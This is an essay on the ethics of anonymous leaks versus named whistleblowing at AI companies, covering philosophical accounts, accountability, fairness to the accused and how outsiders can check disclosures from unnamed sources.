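# Anonymous Leaks and Named Whistleblowing at AI Companies: The Ethics of Withholding One's Name

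## What separates an anonymous leak from named whistleblowing?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the industry, under his own name, of gambling with people's lives, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their newest models can ever be safe to release. She relied on more than two dozen sources and named none of them.

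Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as these two and Google DeepMind, are usually called AI labs. Their employees see things that outsiders learn late or never, such as what a model did in tests before release, how long the testers had, and what managers decided when a result was bad. An employee who thinks the public or a regulator ought to know has to decide whether to tell them, and then whether to give their name. Giving a name lets other people question whoever made the claim, but it also lets the employer identify and punish that person.

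AI labs are unusual places to face that decision, partly because there are so few of them. Outside China, only a handful of companies train frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known), so a researcher who falls out with one has perhaps four other places to do the same work. Researchers are scarce too. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a shortage so severe that competition for hires in 2025 pushed pay for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. This gives them leverage, and Curi reports that their employers largely let them criticize rivals and argue about the AI race on X. It is much less clear how much leverage lower-paid employees have. There are also limits to what employers will accept. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said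 that they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe.

Labs tolerate opinions far more readily than technical detail, and they guard their models' designs closely. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. An outsider who hears that a new training method has worked therefore has little public information to check the claim against.

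Much of the sensitive information is known to small teams, such as the people who ran one training run or one round of safety tests. In *Strategy for public interest leaking*, the social scientist Martin (2015) warns that leaking is risky when only a few people have the information, because their employer can easily work out who leaked it. The anonymity set is the group of people who could have been the source. Suppose 300 employees could open a folder of test results, 20 attended the meeting where a manager cut the testing short, and a news story mentions both. The anonymity set is then at most 20 people, and further details can shrink it again.

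Labs also often pay staff partly in equity, as shares that vest (become the employee's own) only after a set period. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports Coxon as saying that Anthropic employees must stay six months for their stock to vest and that he left after four. Mills mentions that Anthropic has since gone public. An employee with equity has something to lose by speaking and a stake in how investors react to the news.

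### Four questions inside one contrast

People usually tell the two acts apart by whether the person gives their name. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, who writes about state secrets, treats both as unauthorized disclosure, which whistleblowers make publicly and leakers make anonymously, according to the review of his book in New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013). Martin, who would like to see more leaking, calls leaks in the public interest "anonymous whistleblowing", which is a contradiction under Sagar's definition. Veeneman warns in *The Whistleblower Project*, a guide for the Society of Professional Journalists, that the difference may be harder to spot than readers think.

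Much of the difficulty comes from treating four questions as one: whether the disclosure reveals wrongdoing or danger, whether the organization authorized it, who receives it, and who knows the source's name. The answers can come in almost any combination. Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave The Guardian documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, named himself within days. If signing one's name is the test, Snowden is a whistleblower and Deep Throat, the secret source who helped The Washington Post report the Watergate scandal, is only a leaker. Martin counts Snowden among the public interest leakers, along with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although both men's names are public.

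Most later researchers start from the definition in *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli. It defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organizations that may be able to do something about them. The definition doesn't require whistleblowers to give their names, and the paper adds that they may stay anonymous, citing Deep Throat as an example.

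The word "illegitimate" in that definition is hard to apply. Near and Miceli take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber: an activity is legitimate when the organization's members and society accept that the organization has the authority to carry it out. They concede that illegitimacy depends on the whistleblower's judgment, and that managers may think the same activity perfectly correct. They also exclude employees who merely suggest improvements to things they dislike. That distinction is difficult to draw at an AI lab, because a company that trains a dangerous model may break no law and may have announced the plan in advance. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. A strict reader of Near and Miceli could therefore classify his signed resignation as dissent rather than whistleblowing.

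The philosopher Sissela Bok's wording fits such cases better. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) describes whistleblowers as people who raise an alarm from inside their own organization about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Neglect covers a safety test that a team rushed without meaning harm. Together, the two accounts give a definition that suits AI labs: whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure, to someone who may be able to act on it, of what the insider believes is wrongdoing or serious danger.

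Bok also found dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation in whistleblowing, a list repeated in a student essay, OStatic's *Critical Issue Analysis Does Blowing The Whistle Violate Company Loyalty?*. The whistleblower openly disagrees with the people in charge, turns on his or her own side, and holds somebody responsible. Ronald Duska argues that a company is not the sort of thing to which anyone can owe loyalty, according to Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter on whistleblowing. If Duska is right, the employee may still have promised to keep confidences, and has still accused someone. Anonymity changes the accusation most, because managers may have to answer in public to a critic they cannot identify.

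A leak is any unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to outsiders, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing. An engineer who tells a reporter when a model will launch has leaked but is not a whistleblower. Whistleblowing can also happen without a leak. Near and Miceli point out that auditors and ombudsmen may have an official duty to report wrongdoing. That duty may not protect them. Near and Miceli cite a US Defense Department auditor who said he was moved against his will after he reported overcharging by a supplier of aircraft parts.

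Some disclosures are both leaks and whistleblowing, and deciding which ones requires arguing the particular case. In *What Is a Leak, Who Is a Whistleblower?*, Çalışkan examines the leak about the Turkish national intelligence service's part in supplying weapons to jihadist militants in Syria, and asks whether it served the public interest well enough to count as whistleblowing.

A plant looks like a leak, but the organization's leaders approved it. Martin mentions the government version, in which senior officials disclose plans for a new policy to test the public's reaction. A reader who sees the source described only as "a person familiar with the matter" cannot tell a plant from a leak.

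Near and Miceli found that scholars disagreed substantially about who must receive a disclosure for it to count as whistleblowing. Some counted only complaints to outsiders, while others also accepted complaints inside the organization if they went beyond the immediate supervisor. The 1985 definition admits both, since a board member may be as able to act on a complaint as a regulator is. An employee of an AI lab might go to the board, a government agency, a lawyer or a reporter, or might post on X. An intermediary is a journalist, lawyer, regulator or organization that stands between the insider and the public. An insider who goes through one can be anonymous to the public but well known to the intermediary.

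### Degrees of anonymity

Organizations that handle complaints have long distinguished confidential reports from anonymous ones. *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, a 2017 guide from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, defines a report as confidential if the person gives a name on condition that the recipient does not reveal it without consent. An anonymous report includes no name. Two other situations matter for AI labs. In one, the recipient has proof that the source works at the company but does not know which employee it is. In the other, somebody has exposed a source who meant to keep their name secret.

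| Position of the source | Who knows the name | Who can question the source | Who can punish the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Everyone | Anyone, though the source may refuse to answer | The employer, the courts, later employers, public opinion |
| Confidential | The intermediary | The intermediary, who can pass on other people's questions | The intermediary, by dropping the source; the employer only if it finds out |
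| Verified but unnamed insider | Nobody, or only whoever checked the source's employment | The recipient, for as long as the source keeps a channel open | Nobody, unless someone works out the name |
| Fully anonymous | Nobody | Nobody, unless the source left a way to reply | Nobody, unless someone works out the name |
| Unmasked against his or her will | Whoever exposed the source, and soon the employer or the public | Anyone who has learned the name | The same people who can punish a named source, at a time the source did not choose |

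Most of the people whom newspapers call "anonymous sources" belong in the second row, because the reporter knows who they are. When Mills quotes "one researcher", she presumably knows which researcher and could call back with another question. Deep Throat, Near and Miceli's standard example of an anonymous whistleblower, was also a confidential source. The reporter Bob Woodward knew all along that he was Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, and the public found out in 2005. Felt was anonymous only to the public and to the people he was exposing.

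The objection that nobody can question an "anonymous source" is true of a letter with no return address but exaggerated for a confidential source, because one person can question that source. The public still has to rely on how well that person did so.

Sources also move between rows, often without meaning to. Chelsea Manning passed US military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, a website set up to receive documents from anonymous sources. Martin recounts that another person, not the site, exposed her, and that she was arrested and imprisoned. Transparency International warns that confidentiality grows harder to keep as more people learn of a report, and that someone may be able to trace it to its author from the content alone. It also relays some employers' caution that anonymous reporters may later miss out on support and protection because no document ties them to the disclosure. If an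 employer identifies and dismisses a fully anonymous source, the source could have trouble proving that the dismissal was retaliation for the disclosure. Transparency International believes the law should fully protect people who are identified without their consent.

Near and Miceli's model divides whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it; the organization decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the whistleblower. Anonymity most directly affects the punishment, since managers cannot dismiss someone they cannot identify. It may also influence whether the activity stops because, as Near and Miceli note, it can affect how credible the complaint seems. They cite a 1981 survey that asked US federal employees which two considerations would influence them most. About 80% chose effectiveness, and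 about 40% chose protection from retaliation. These employees were describing their own motives 45 years ago, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for AI researchers. Still, the two considerations can conflict when a source chooses an option from the table, if an unsigned complaint is safer to make but easier to ignore.

### Separating the name from the disclosure

Frederick Elliston, in *Anonymity and whistleblowing* (1982), asked whether employees are justified in disclosing other people's wrongdoing while concealing their own identities. He distinguished anonymity from secrecy and from privacy. The public never hears about a secret complaint, but an anonymous complaint may be on the front page without its author's name. Privacy concerns facts about a person's life that others have no claim to know, and it is at least doubtful that the authorship of a public accusation is one of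 them.

Elliston's question is easiest to answer if we hold the disclosure itself fixed. Suppose an employee is justified in telling a regulator or a reporter that a lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run. The danger is serious, the employee has checked the facts as far as anyone in that position could, and complaining to managers has failed or plainly would. The remaining question is whether the employee may withhold their name.

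To judge anonymity on its own, we have to assume that the disclosure itself is justified. Otherwise, every objection to breaking a confidence gets mistaken for an objection to anonymity. Selling a model's design to a competitor, for example, is wrong whether or not the seller gives a name. Even a justified disclosure can be wrong to make anonymously if readers can't judge the claim without knowing who made it, or if a colleague is left under suspicion for it.

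## Does accountability require disclosers to give their names?

The fullest case for requiring a name comes from Rahul Sagar's 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, which is about governments. Sagar does not want to stop leaks, because he thinks they are the main way outsiders learn of hidden wrongdoing. He argues that judges and members of Congress can rarely check what a president does in secret, because they depend on the president's own staff for information and tend to defer to the staff's judgment. But he worries about who makes the leaks.

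Sagar's argument begins with who has the authority to decide what stays secret. A democracy lets its government keep some secrets, and elected officials and their appointees choose which ones. A leaker overrides that choice. *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2018) quotes Sagar's complaint that private actors then in effect make "vital decisions on matters of national security". Sagar calls this "a form of usurpation", according to a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books.

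The argument also holds that nobody has reason to assume the leaker's judgment is more honest than the official's. In a passage that Appleby's *Grey zone* (2014) reproduces, Sagar writes that subordinates may have grudges, reporters have careers to make and publishers have advertising to sell. Sagar's 2007 article, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, had already asked why people who distrust secretive officials should trust secretive leakers any more. The public therefore has to be able to examine the leaker's motives, which normally requires knowing who the leaker is. The book's chapter on this point, *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, defines the purpose narrowly: the public must be able to judge whether the official's view of what counts as an abuse is disinterested.

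Noden (2016), in *Politics*, lists five conditions that a leak must meet. The disclosure must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and pose no disproportionate threat to public safety. The leaker must use the least drastic means and, as the last condition, disclose their identity. Reviewers explain "least drastic means" differently. In the Claremont Review of Books, it means trying every channel inside the government before going to the press, while Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, quotes a version in which the disclosure must be as limited in scope and scale as possible. An insider who went straight to a reporter with a single page would fail the first version but might pass the second.

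Sagar thinks disclosers should give their names except when they reveal gross wrongdoing, such as American soldiers' abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. He reasons that having to identify themselves deters even well-intentioned officials, and that some abuses are too serious to risk the public never hearing about them. Aftergood stresses that Sagar makes this exception to bring out the information, not for the leaker's sake. On this view, sufficiently valuable information can outweigh the need for a name.

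Abu Ghraib, however, is an unusually easy case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* recounts that Americans learned of the abuse because a soldier defied orders and gave photographs to The New Yorker and the television program 60 Minutes. Viewers could see what the photographs showed without knowing anything about the soldier. An employee who reports that a manager at an AI lab cut a round of safety tests short will rarely have evidence like that, and colleagues may disagree about whether the manager did anything wrong. Forrester (2013) objects in *When states keep secrets, who decides which ones are worth keeping?* that many of the wrongs states conceal, including mass surveillance, fall below the standard that Abu Ghraib sets. Most of what worries employees of AI labs would also fall below that standard.

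Three reviewers applied the conditions to Edward Snowden and agreed on little except that he had named himself. Aftergood thought he appeared to meet most of them, if not all. The journalist Jack Shafer, in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), accepted his evidence but thought he failed the first condition, because the surveillance he exposed might have been lawful. The Claremont Review of Books credited him only with giving his name. The other conditions require judgments about the matters in dispute. Whether he gave his name is much easier to check, but it is little help in deciding whether the surveillance was wrong.

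Shafer also points out that many leakers are never held to Sagar's test. Officials pass secrets to reporters almost daily, anonymously and with their superiors' permission, and the government tolerates these leaks because they serve its interests. A duty to give one's name would therefore fall mainly on dissenters. If an AI lab's leaders can plant a flattering story through "a person familiar with the matter" while a worried tester has to be named, readers will hear more from the leaders.

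The rule may also favor the wrong dissenters. Appleby notes that Sagar himself admits people who would name themselves without legal protection are more likely to be moral absolutists, convinced they are right and impatient with compromise. Sagar wants names partly because he fears private individuals with poor judgment, but a strict naming rule could leave the public hearing mostly from them.

### The comparison with civil disobedience

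Much of the intuition that disclosers should give their names comes from civil disobedience. In *Civil disobedience and whistleblowing*, Elliston (1982) compared citizens who protest against their government's laws or actions with employees who disclose their employer's misconduct. He asked the same questions about both groups, including whether they should try approved channels first and whether they may withhold their identity.

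The traditional view of civil disobedience is that protesters should act in the open. Martin Luther King, quoted in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015), wanted them to break the law "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". The philosopher John Rawls likewise thought that civil disobedience had to be public and that protesters should accept punishment. By doing so, they show that they are sincere and respect the law in general even while breaking part of it.

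Judge T.S. Ellis applied this standard to leaks in a 2009 hearing. Aftergood quotes him as saying that breaking the law to disclose a secret could be acceptable if the person stood up and took the consequences. Giving a name would not be enough for Ellis, or for a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books who wanted willingness to face prosecution as a sixth condition and condemned Snowden for speaking from Hong Kong and Russia.

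Sagar himself had doubts about the comparison. In his 2007 article, he observed that protesters bear the penalty for their own lawbreaking, whereas someone who leaks security secrets also puts other citizens at risk. He added that people can study the motives of a public protester but not those of a secret leaker. Requiring leakers to identify themselves removes only the second difference.

Other philosophers have attacked the traditional account of civil disobedience, and Delmas collects several of their objections. Brian Smart points out that protesters who warn the authorities beforehand may be arrested before they can act. Kimberley Brownlee argues that if people have a moral right to disobey and exercise it justifiably, the state ought not to punish them, so willingness to be punished can't be a requirement. The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in 2014 that Snowden met most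 of the demanding tests for civil disobedience, although he had fled abroad.

Delmas describes leaking state secrets as "political vigilantism", meaning that the leaker crosses the boundaries around those secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. She thinks it can be justified if the information concerns serious wrongdoing or policies that the public ought to debate, and if the leaker first tries lawful routes that have some chance of working and takes care to limit the harm. She does not require leakers to give their names, and she explicitly defends anonymous disclosure because of the harm people face when they are identified.

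She also argues that leakers can prove their sincerity without accepting punishment, and cites Snowden's exile as an example. This argument doesn't help an anonymous source, because nobody can see what an unknown person has given up.

Boot thinks protesting and leaking differ too much for a right to one to support a right to the other. A protest rarely changes a law immediately, since the protesters still have to persuade other people. A leaker can immediately and single-handedly undo a decision to keep something secret, and the damage may be greater. He gives the example of Morton Seligman, who leaked decoded Japanese naval messages to a journalist during the Second World War. The Chicago Tribune then published a story that could have alerted Japan that the Americans had broken its code. Requiring leakers to identify themselves might make them more careful, but it would not repair the damage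 from a leak.

I find a further difference more important than either of these, and the writers above do not dwell on it. 

When civil rights protesters sat at segregated lunch counters, everyone knew the rule, and people argued about whether the protesters were right to break it. When an insider claims that a lab skipped a safety test, people first need to know whether it did. Accepting punishment shows that the insider believes the claim, but the insider could still be wrong. For example, an engineer who attended one meeting may not know that the team ran the test a week later.

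*Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021) argues that whistleblowing can be an ordinary practice within institutions as well as a last resort. Nobody expects auditors to prove their sincerity by risking their careers. If reporting danger were an ordinary part of working at an AI lab, it would be odd to expect testers to do so.

### What a name provides

If disclosers give their names, the public may be able to question them, punish them if their claims are false, and find evidence of why they spoke. Even a confidential source provides some of this.

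Anonymity interferes least with questioning, since a reporter can still question the source. But the reporter may not know enough about testing AI models to think of the right questions, such as whether the lab had already run the missing test on a nearly identical model. Researchers at other labs would probably ask a named source that within hours, although the source might decline to answer. Sagar wants the media to filter claims from unnamed sources, and Appleby replies that journalists and publishers have their own interests, which may not match the public's.

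When an anonymous leak proves false, the punishment falls largely on whoever published it. In his 2007 article, Sagar recalls Judith Miller, the New York Times reporter whose anonymously sourced stories about Iraqi weapons helped make the case for war. When no weapons turned up, other journalists criticized her use of sources, which Sagar takes as a sign that a competitive press can police itself. But such criticism disciplines reporters more than their sources, since a source whom readers can't identify has no reputation with them to lose. Reporters could hold sources partly accountable by promising confidentiality only on condition that the source does not knowingly lie.

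A name exposes the source to punishment for true claims as well as false ones, and the employer may act long before anyone establishes whether the claims are true.

Evidence of motive depends most on what the recipient chooses to pass on. Because Coxon gave his name, readers could learn that he had left Anthropic before any of his stock vested, which makes it harder to suspect him of speaking for money. Readers of Mills's article cannot tell whether "one researcher" owns shares, has an offer from a competitor or has just lost an argument with a manager. Mills could ask the researcher about these things and report the answers without giving the name.

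Even when disclosers give their names, their motives may remain in dispute. Sagar's *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015) assessed whether Snowden's disclosures were justified. A *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015) in *Ethics & International Affairs* accused Sagar of caricaturing Snowden and barely mentioning Snowden's own words. Snowden had explained himself in public, yet scholars still disagreed about what he believed. Forrester thinks the search for good intentions distracts from what whistleblowers reveal.

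### From states to companies

Sagar's argument depends on the democratic authority of the officials whom a leaker overrides. Voters did not elect the managers of Anthropic or OpenAI, or ask them to decide what the public may know about dangerous models. Delmas believes that the duty to respect a state's secrets weakens as the state becomes less democratic. On that reasoning, a company has no democratic claim to secrecy.

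American law also treats the two cases differently. People who leak classified documents can go to prison, but Delmas notes that some corporate whistleblowers can receive a share of the money they help the government save. The former banker Bradley Birkenfeld received $104 million. In such cases, elected lawmakers have sided with whistleblowers, at least when they go to the authorities.

An employment contract is the obvious substitute for democratic authority as a reason not to leak. Boot gives three reasons why leaking state secrets is wrong unless something weightier justifies it: the leaker breaks a promise, violates the duties of a public office and overrides a democratic decision. The first reason also applies at companies, since AI labs can require confidentiality agreements. Boot takes from Kant the argument that if people made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would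 believe a promise, and this holds whoever receives the promise. The second reason applies less well, because Boot bases a civil servant's duty to obey on a responsibility to the democratic constitution.

Breaking a promise of confidentiality wrongs the employer whether or not the employee signs the disclosure. The contract might oblige the employee to answer to the employer, but it doesn't give newspaper readers a right to know the employee's name.

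The argument from property has the same limitation. A lab that has paid for years of research has a fair claim to stop competitors from taking its training methods, and a court needs a defendant before it can award damages. This is a reason to identify someone who leaks a method, but a weaker reason to identify someone who reveals that the lab canceled a safety test. Compensating an owner is also different from making the source accountable to the public.

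Security comes closest to replacing Sagar's premise. Publishing some of a lab's secrets could hurt outsiders, such as ways around a model's safeguards or the model's weights, the numbers that would let someone else run a copy. An employee who publishes these risks the safety of people who never authorized it. But the lab's managers also risk other people's safety, and they have no better mandate. When two private parties disagree about a danger to everyone else, there is a good case for taking the dispute to a regulator or legislature, which has public authority.

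Sagar rejects that solution for state secrets because the overseers would also work in secret, so citizens could not tell whether they were doing their job. This objection is weaker for a regulator of companies, which can usually publish much of what it finds. Security therefore matters more to what employees disclose, and to whom, than to whether they give their names. An exception is an employee who leaks classified material from a lab's government work, since Sagar's objection applies there.

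Sagar's worry about manipulation applies equally to companies. Investors, legislators and ordinary readers act on stories about AI labs, and they have good reason to ask whose interests a story serves. Someone competent therefore needs to know who the source is and examine them. His stronger conclusion, that the public should normally know as well, has much less support when the employer is a company.

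### What fairness owes the accused

People accused in a disclosure have their own claim to know who is accusing them. Suppose a newspaper reports, on the word of two unnamed employees, that an executive told a team to leave a bad result out of a safety report. The executive can't ask them what they heard, show that one of them missed the meeting, or point out that the other had just been passed over for promotion. The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. A newspaper can't send anyone to prison, but the executive could still lose a job and a reputation over a story that may be wrong.

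The loss is greatest when the accusation rests entirely on what the sources say. If the newspaper has an email containing the order, the executive can dispute its authenticity or explain the context without knowing who supplied it. But if the newspaper has only two people's memories of a conversation, the executive's defense may depend on knowing who they are.

It also matters whom the story accuses. A company accused of allowing five days for tests that needed thirty has records, lawyers and a press office, but a team leader facing the same accusation may have none of these, and the company may forbid them to speak.

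A right of reply meets part of the claim. The reporter puts the specific allegations to the accused before publication, gives them time to respond and prints the response. This can bring out facts that the source didn't know. Sagar told Noden that what looks like wrongdoing from outside might be "part of a very complicated game". At an AI lab the explanation could be much simpler. For example, an outside contractor may have run the test that the source thought the lab had skipped.

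Accused executives can reply usefully only to a specific allegation, but specific details can expose the source. An executive can say little in response to a charge that they "put pressure on staff". If the charge is that they stopped the biology tests after a meeting on 4 March, they can answer it, but they may also remember who was there. A reporter who finds a document or a second witness can sometimes base the allegation on that evidence instead, which gives the executive something specific to answer and reveals less about the original source.

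Even if the accused can reply in full, they cannot test the source's honesty, so the reporter has to do it for them. The reporter should press the source about grudges, gaps in memory and secondhand information as hard as their lawyer would. The accused may be able to sue the publisher, but in the United States public figures must prove that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and few can.

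Fairness requires more for punishing someone than for investigating them. An unnamed employee's complaint can justify an investigation by a board or regulator, but the board should not dismiss an executive over it unless investigators find supporting evidence and the executive has a chance to see and contest that evidence. If the source won't speak even to the investigators and nothing else supports the complaint, the executive should keep the job, even though the complaint may be true.

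## Can outsiders check a claim whose source is unnamed?

A board that wants supporting evidence can order its staff to hand over the test records, but newspaper readers can't, and they usually have to decide what to believe before any investigation has finished.

To check a claim from inside an AI lab, someone has to find out whether the source works there and had access to the facts, and whether the claim is true. A name helps most with confirming employment, because anyone can look up a named researcher's job history, and real employees will soon expose an impostor. But a reporter can also check employment privately, for example by looking at a work badge or asking for a message from a company email account. Some cryptographic methods also let people prove that they work somewhere without revealing which employee they are.

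A source's access is harder to establish, even with a name. A job title may show that someone works on safety testing, but not that they could open a particular folder or were in the room when a manager canceled a test. The reporter can ask for details that only someone with access would know, such as the order in which the team ran the tests, and compare them with what another insider remembers. Those details are also the most likely to identify the source if published, so the reporter often leaves the best evidence of access out of the story.

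A source's name helps only indirectly in checking whether a claim is true. Being named makes lying riskier for the source but does little to prevent honest mistakes, though someone may correct them sooner. A reporter who confirms that a source works at OpenAI and attended a meeting still has to find out what happened there, which is easy to overlook.

### What outsiders can do with a document

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, also credits Politico with the first report and adds that Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says Politico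 cited three people with knowledge of the lobbying.

Readers didn't need to know who those people were, because they had the text of the draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later wrote that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The leaker may therefore have worked in Congress rather than at Anthropic. Where the leaker worked would matter a good deal if the public had only the leaker's word for what was in the bill.

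Even if Anthropic had refused to comment, outsiders could have compared the draft with other records. The draft would have let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino says that this threshold comes directly from California law, which anyone can look up. Anthropic had also published an "Advanced AI Framework" earlier in the year, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented its proposals. Each match is one more detail that a forger would have had to get right, though matches aren't proof, because a forger could have copied from the same sources.

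Policy experts then went through the clauses. Hashim compared them with the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, and found that Anthropic's version set no standards for the outside evaluators who would assess the labs, and let these evaluators certify themselves. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft required a court to consider the harm of blocking a model but did not mention the harm of failing to block it. Anyone could check Calvin's reading against the draft. Within four days, Anthropic said that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

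Mowshowitz's first post on the leak, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collects the reactions of people who had read the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". If Politico had never seen the draft and had only been given one of these verdicts by an unnamed source, readers would have learned more about the source's opinions than about the bill.

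People can disagree about what a document shows even when it is genuine. Mowshowitz took the draft as a sign that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Cimino replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. Readers can't determine from the text which of them is right about Anthropic's motives. Similarly, a leaked test schedule could be authentic and show five days of testing even though managers later added three more weeks.

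Specific claims are easier to check than vague ones. "The testing was reckless" contains no specific fact to check. If a source says "the lab tested the model for dangerous biology skills for five days in March," outsiders still have only the source's word at first, but the lab has records that could confirm or refute the claim, and it may publish some of them when it releases the model.

### Arguments and testimony

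Insiders often combine what they have seen with an argument about what it means. In *Anonymous Arguments*, the philosopher Aberdein asks whether people need to know who made an argument to judge it properly.

One of Aberdein's examples is a 2020 dispute between The New York Times and Scott Alexander, a blogger who did not want the newspaper to print his full name. Aberdein points out that the Times was interested in Alexander's arguments and did not plan to use him as a source for claims it couldn't otherwise confirm. He contrasts this with Night Jack, a British blog by a serving police officer, whom The Times of London later unmasked. Night Jack was valuable mainly because its readers believed the author had inside knowledge.

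Aberdein argues that a sound deduction deserves a very high degree of belief even if nobody can identify its author. He mentions a paper that Albert Einstein submitted to the *Physical Review* in 1936. When the editor sent him an anonymous expert's criticisms, Einstein refused to answer them and took the paper elsewhere. The expert, Howard Robertson, was right, and the published paper had a substantially different conclusion. Physicists could work through Robertson's reasoning without knowing it was his.

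Most arguments are less conclusive than that, and for these Aberdein thinks readers should give an anonymous author somewhat less credence, partly because they can't check for conflicts of interest, including some the author may have innocently overlooked. He would discount an argument most heavily if nobody knows who made it, and less if readers have very good reason to trust an editor or other third party who vouches for the author. But he thinks dismissing every anonymous argument would be a mistake.

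An unnamed tester at an AI lab might argue that one of the lab's published tests can't detect a dangerous skill because it gives the model too little time to finish the task. Outside researchers can evaluate that argument from the published description of the test. If the tester adds that managers knew about the flaw and released the model anyway, outsiders must rely on testimony. Argument and testimony are easily confused when testimony supplies a premise. "The lab promised thirty days of testing and did five, so it broke its promise" is logical, but it is no more reliable than the source's claim about the five days.

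### Would requiring names make reports more reliable?

Fewer people would probably make false claims if they had to sign them. Whether the remaining claims would be more reliable depends on how many truthful people would also stay silent.

Suppose a lab could have cut its safety testing short in 100 cases and did so in 20. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Anonymous reports | Names required |
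|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report when the lab cut testing | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a report when it did not | 5% | 1% |
| True reports | 6 | 1 |
| False reports | 4 | 0.8 |
| Share of reports that are true | 60% | about 56% |

The requirement removes 80% of the false reports but also five of the six true ones, so the remaining reports are slightly less reliable than before.

Before any report, the odds that the lab cut its testing in a given case are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. An anonymous report is six times as likely if the lab cut testing as if it didn't (30% against 5%), which raises the odds to 6 to 4. A named report is only five times as likely (5% against 1%), so it raises them to 5 to 4. Requiring names improves reliability only if it discourages false reports proportionally more than true ones. If the chance of a false named report were 0.5% instead of 1%, about 71% of named reports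 would be true. This could happen, since people who make things up have reason to fear a lawsuit, but it isn't obvious that this fear is stronger than truthful employees' fear of dismissal.

Reliability also depends on how common the misconduct is. If the lab had cut testing in only 5 of the 100 cases, the same anonymous reporting rates would produce an average of 1.5 true reports and 4.75 false ones, so only 24% of the reports would be true. An unnamed source's claim that a lab skipped its tests therefore needs more support if the lab is usually careful than if it has a history of skipping them.

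Some evidence suggests that requiring names would silence many people. *Three essential insights for your whistleblowing management strategy*, published on whistleblowing.co.za by a hotline provider, describes a 2018 survey of 1,900 South African professionals in fields such as accounting and risk management. 56% agreed that they would report unethical conduct at their organization only if they could remain anonymous, and 21% disagreed. But people don't always do what they say they would, and the survey can't show how many of the lost reports would have been true.

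### Evidence from auditors and workplace hotlines

In an accounting study, *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) asked 83 experienced corporate audit committee members to evaluate an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. The paper reported that members found the allegation less credible, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it, when it came through an anonymous channel.

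Nobody should rely on that result, because the journal withdrew the paper. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2015), explains that James Hunton had generated the data and, when asked, did not provide evidence that they were valid. Investigators at his university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his coauthors' knowledge.

*Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012) gave 79 chief audit executives and deputies a report from either an anonymous or an identified source. It also varied whether the alleged fraud exploited weak financial controls, for which the executives might be partly responsible. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, had participants read a simulated exchange between an investigator and an employee reporting financial wrongdoing.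 He found strong evidence that two-way communication can narrow the credibility gap between anonymous and identified whistleblowers, which supports giving anonymous sources a way to answer questions. In experiments like these, however, the researchers write the allegations, so the results can show how much people trust anonymous reports but not how often real ones are true.

Workplace hotlines provide better evidence on accuracy, because investigators check actual complaints. The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports received by 4,052 organizations in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and software for managing complaints, so it has an interest in showing that they work. At the median organization, investigators found half of the named reports at least partly correct, compared with about a third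 of the anonymous ones.

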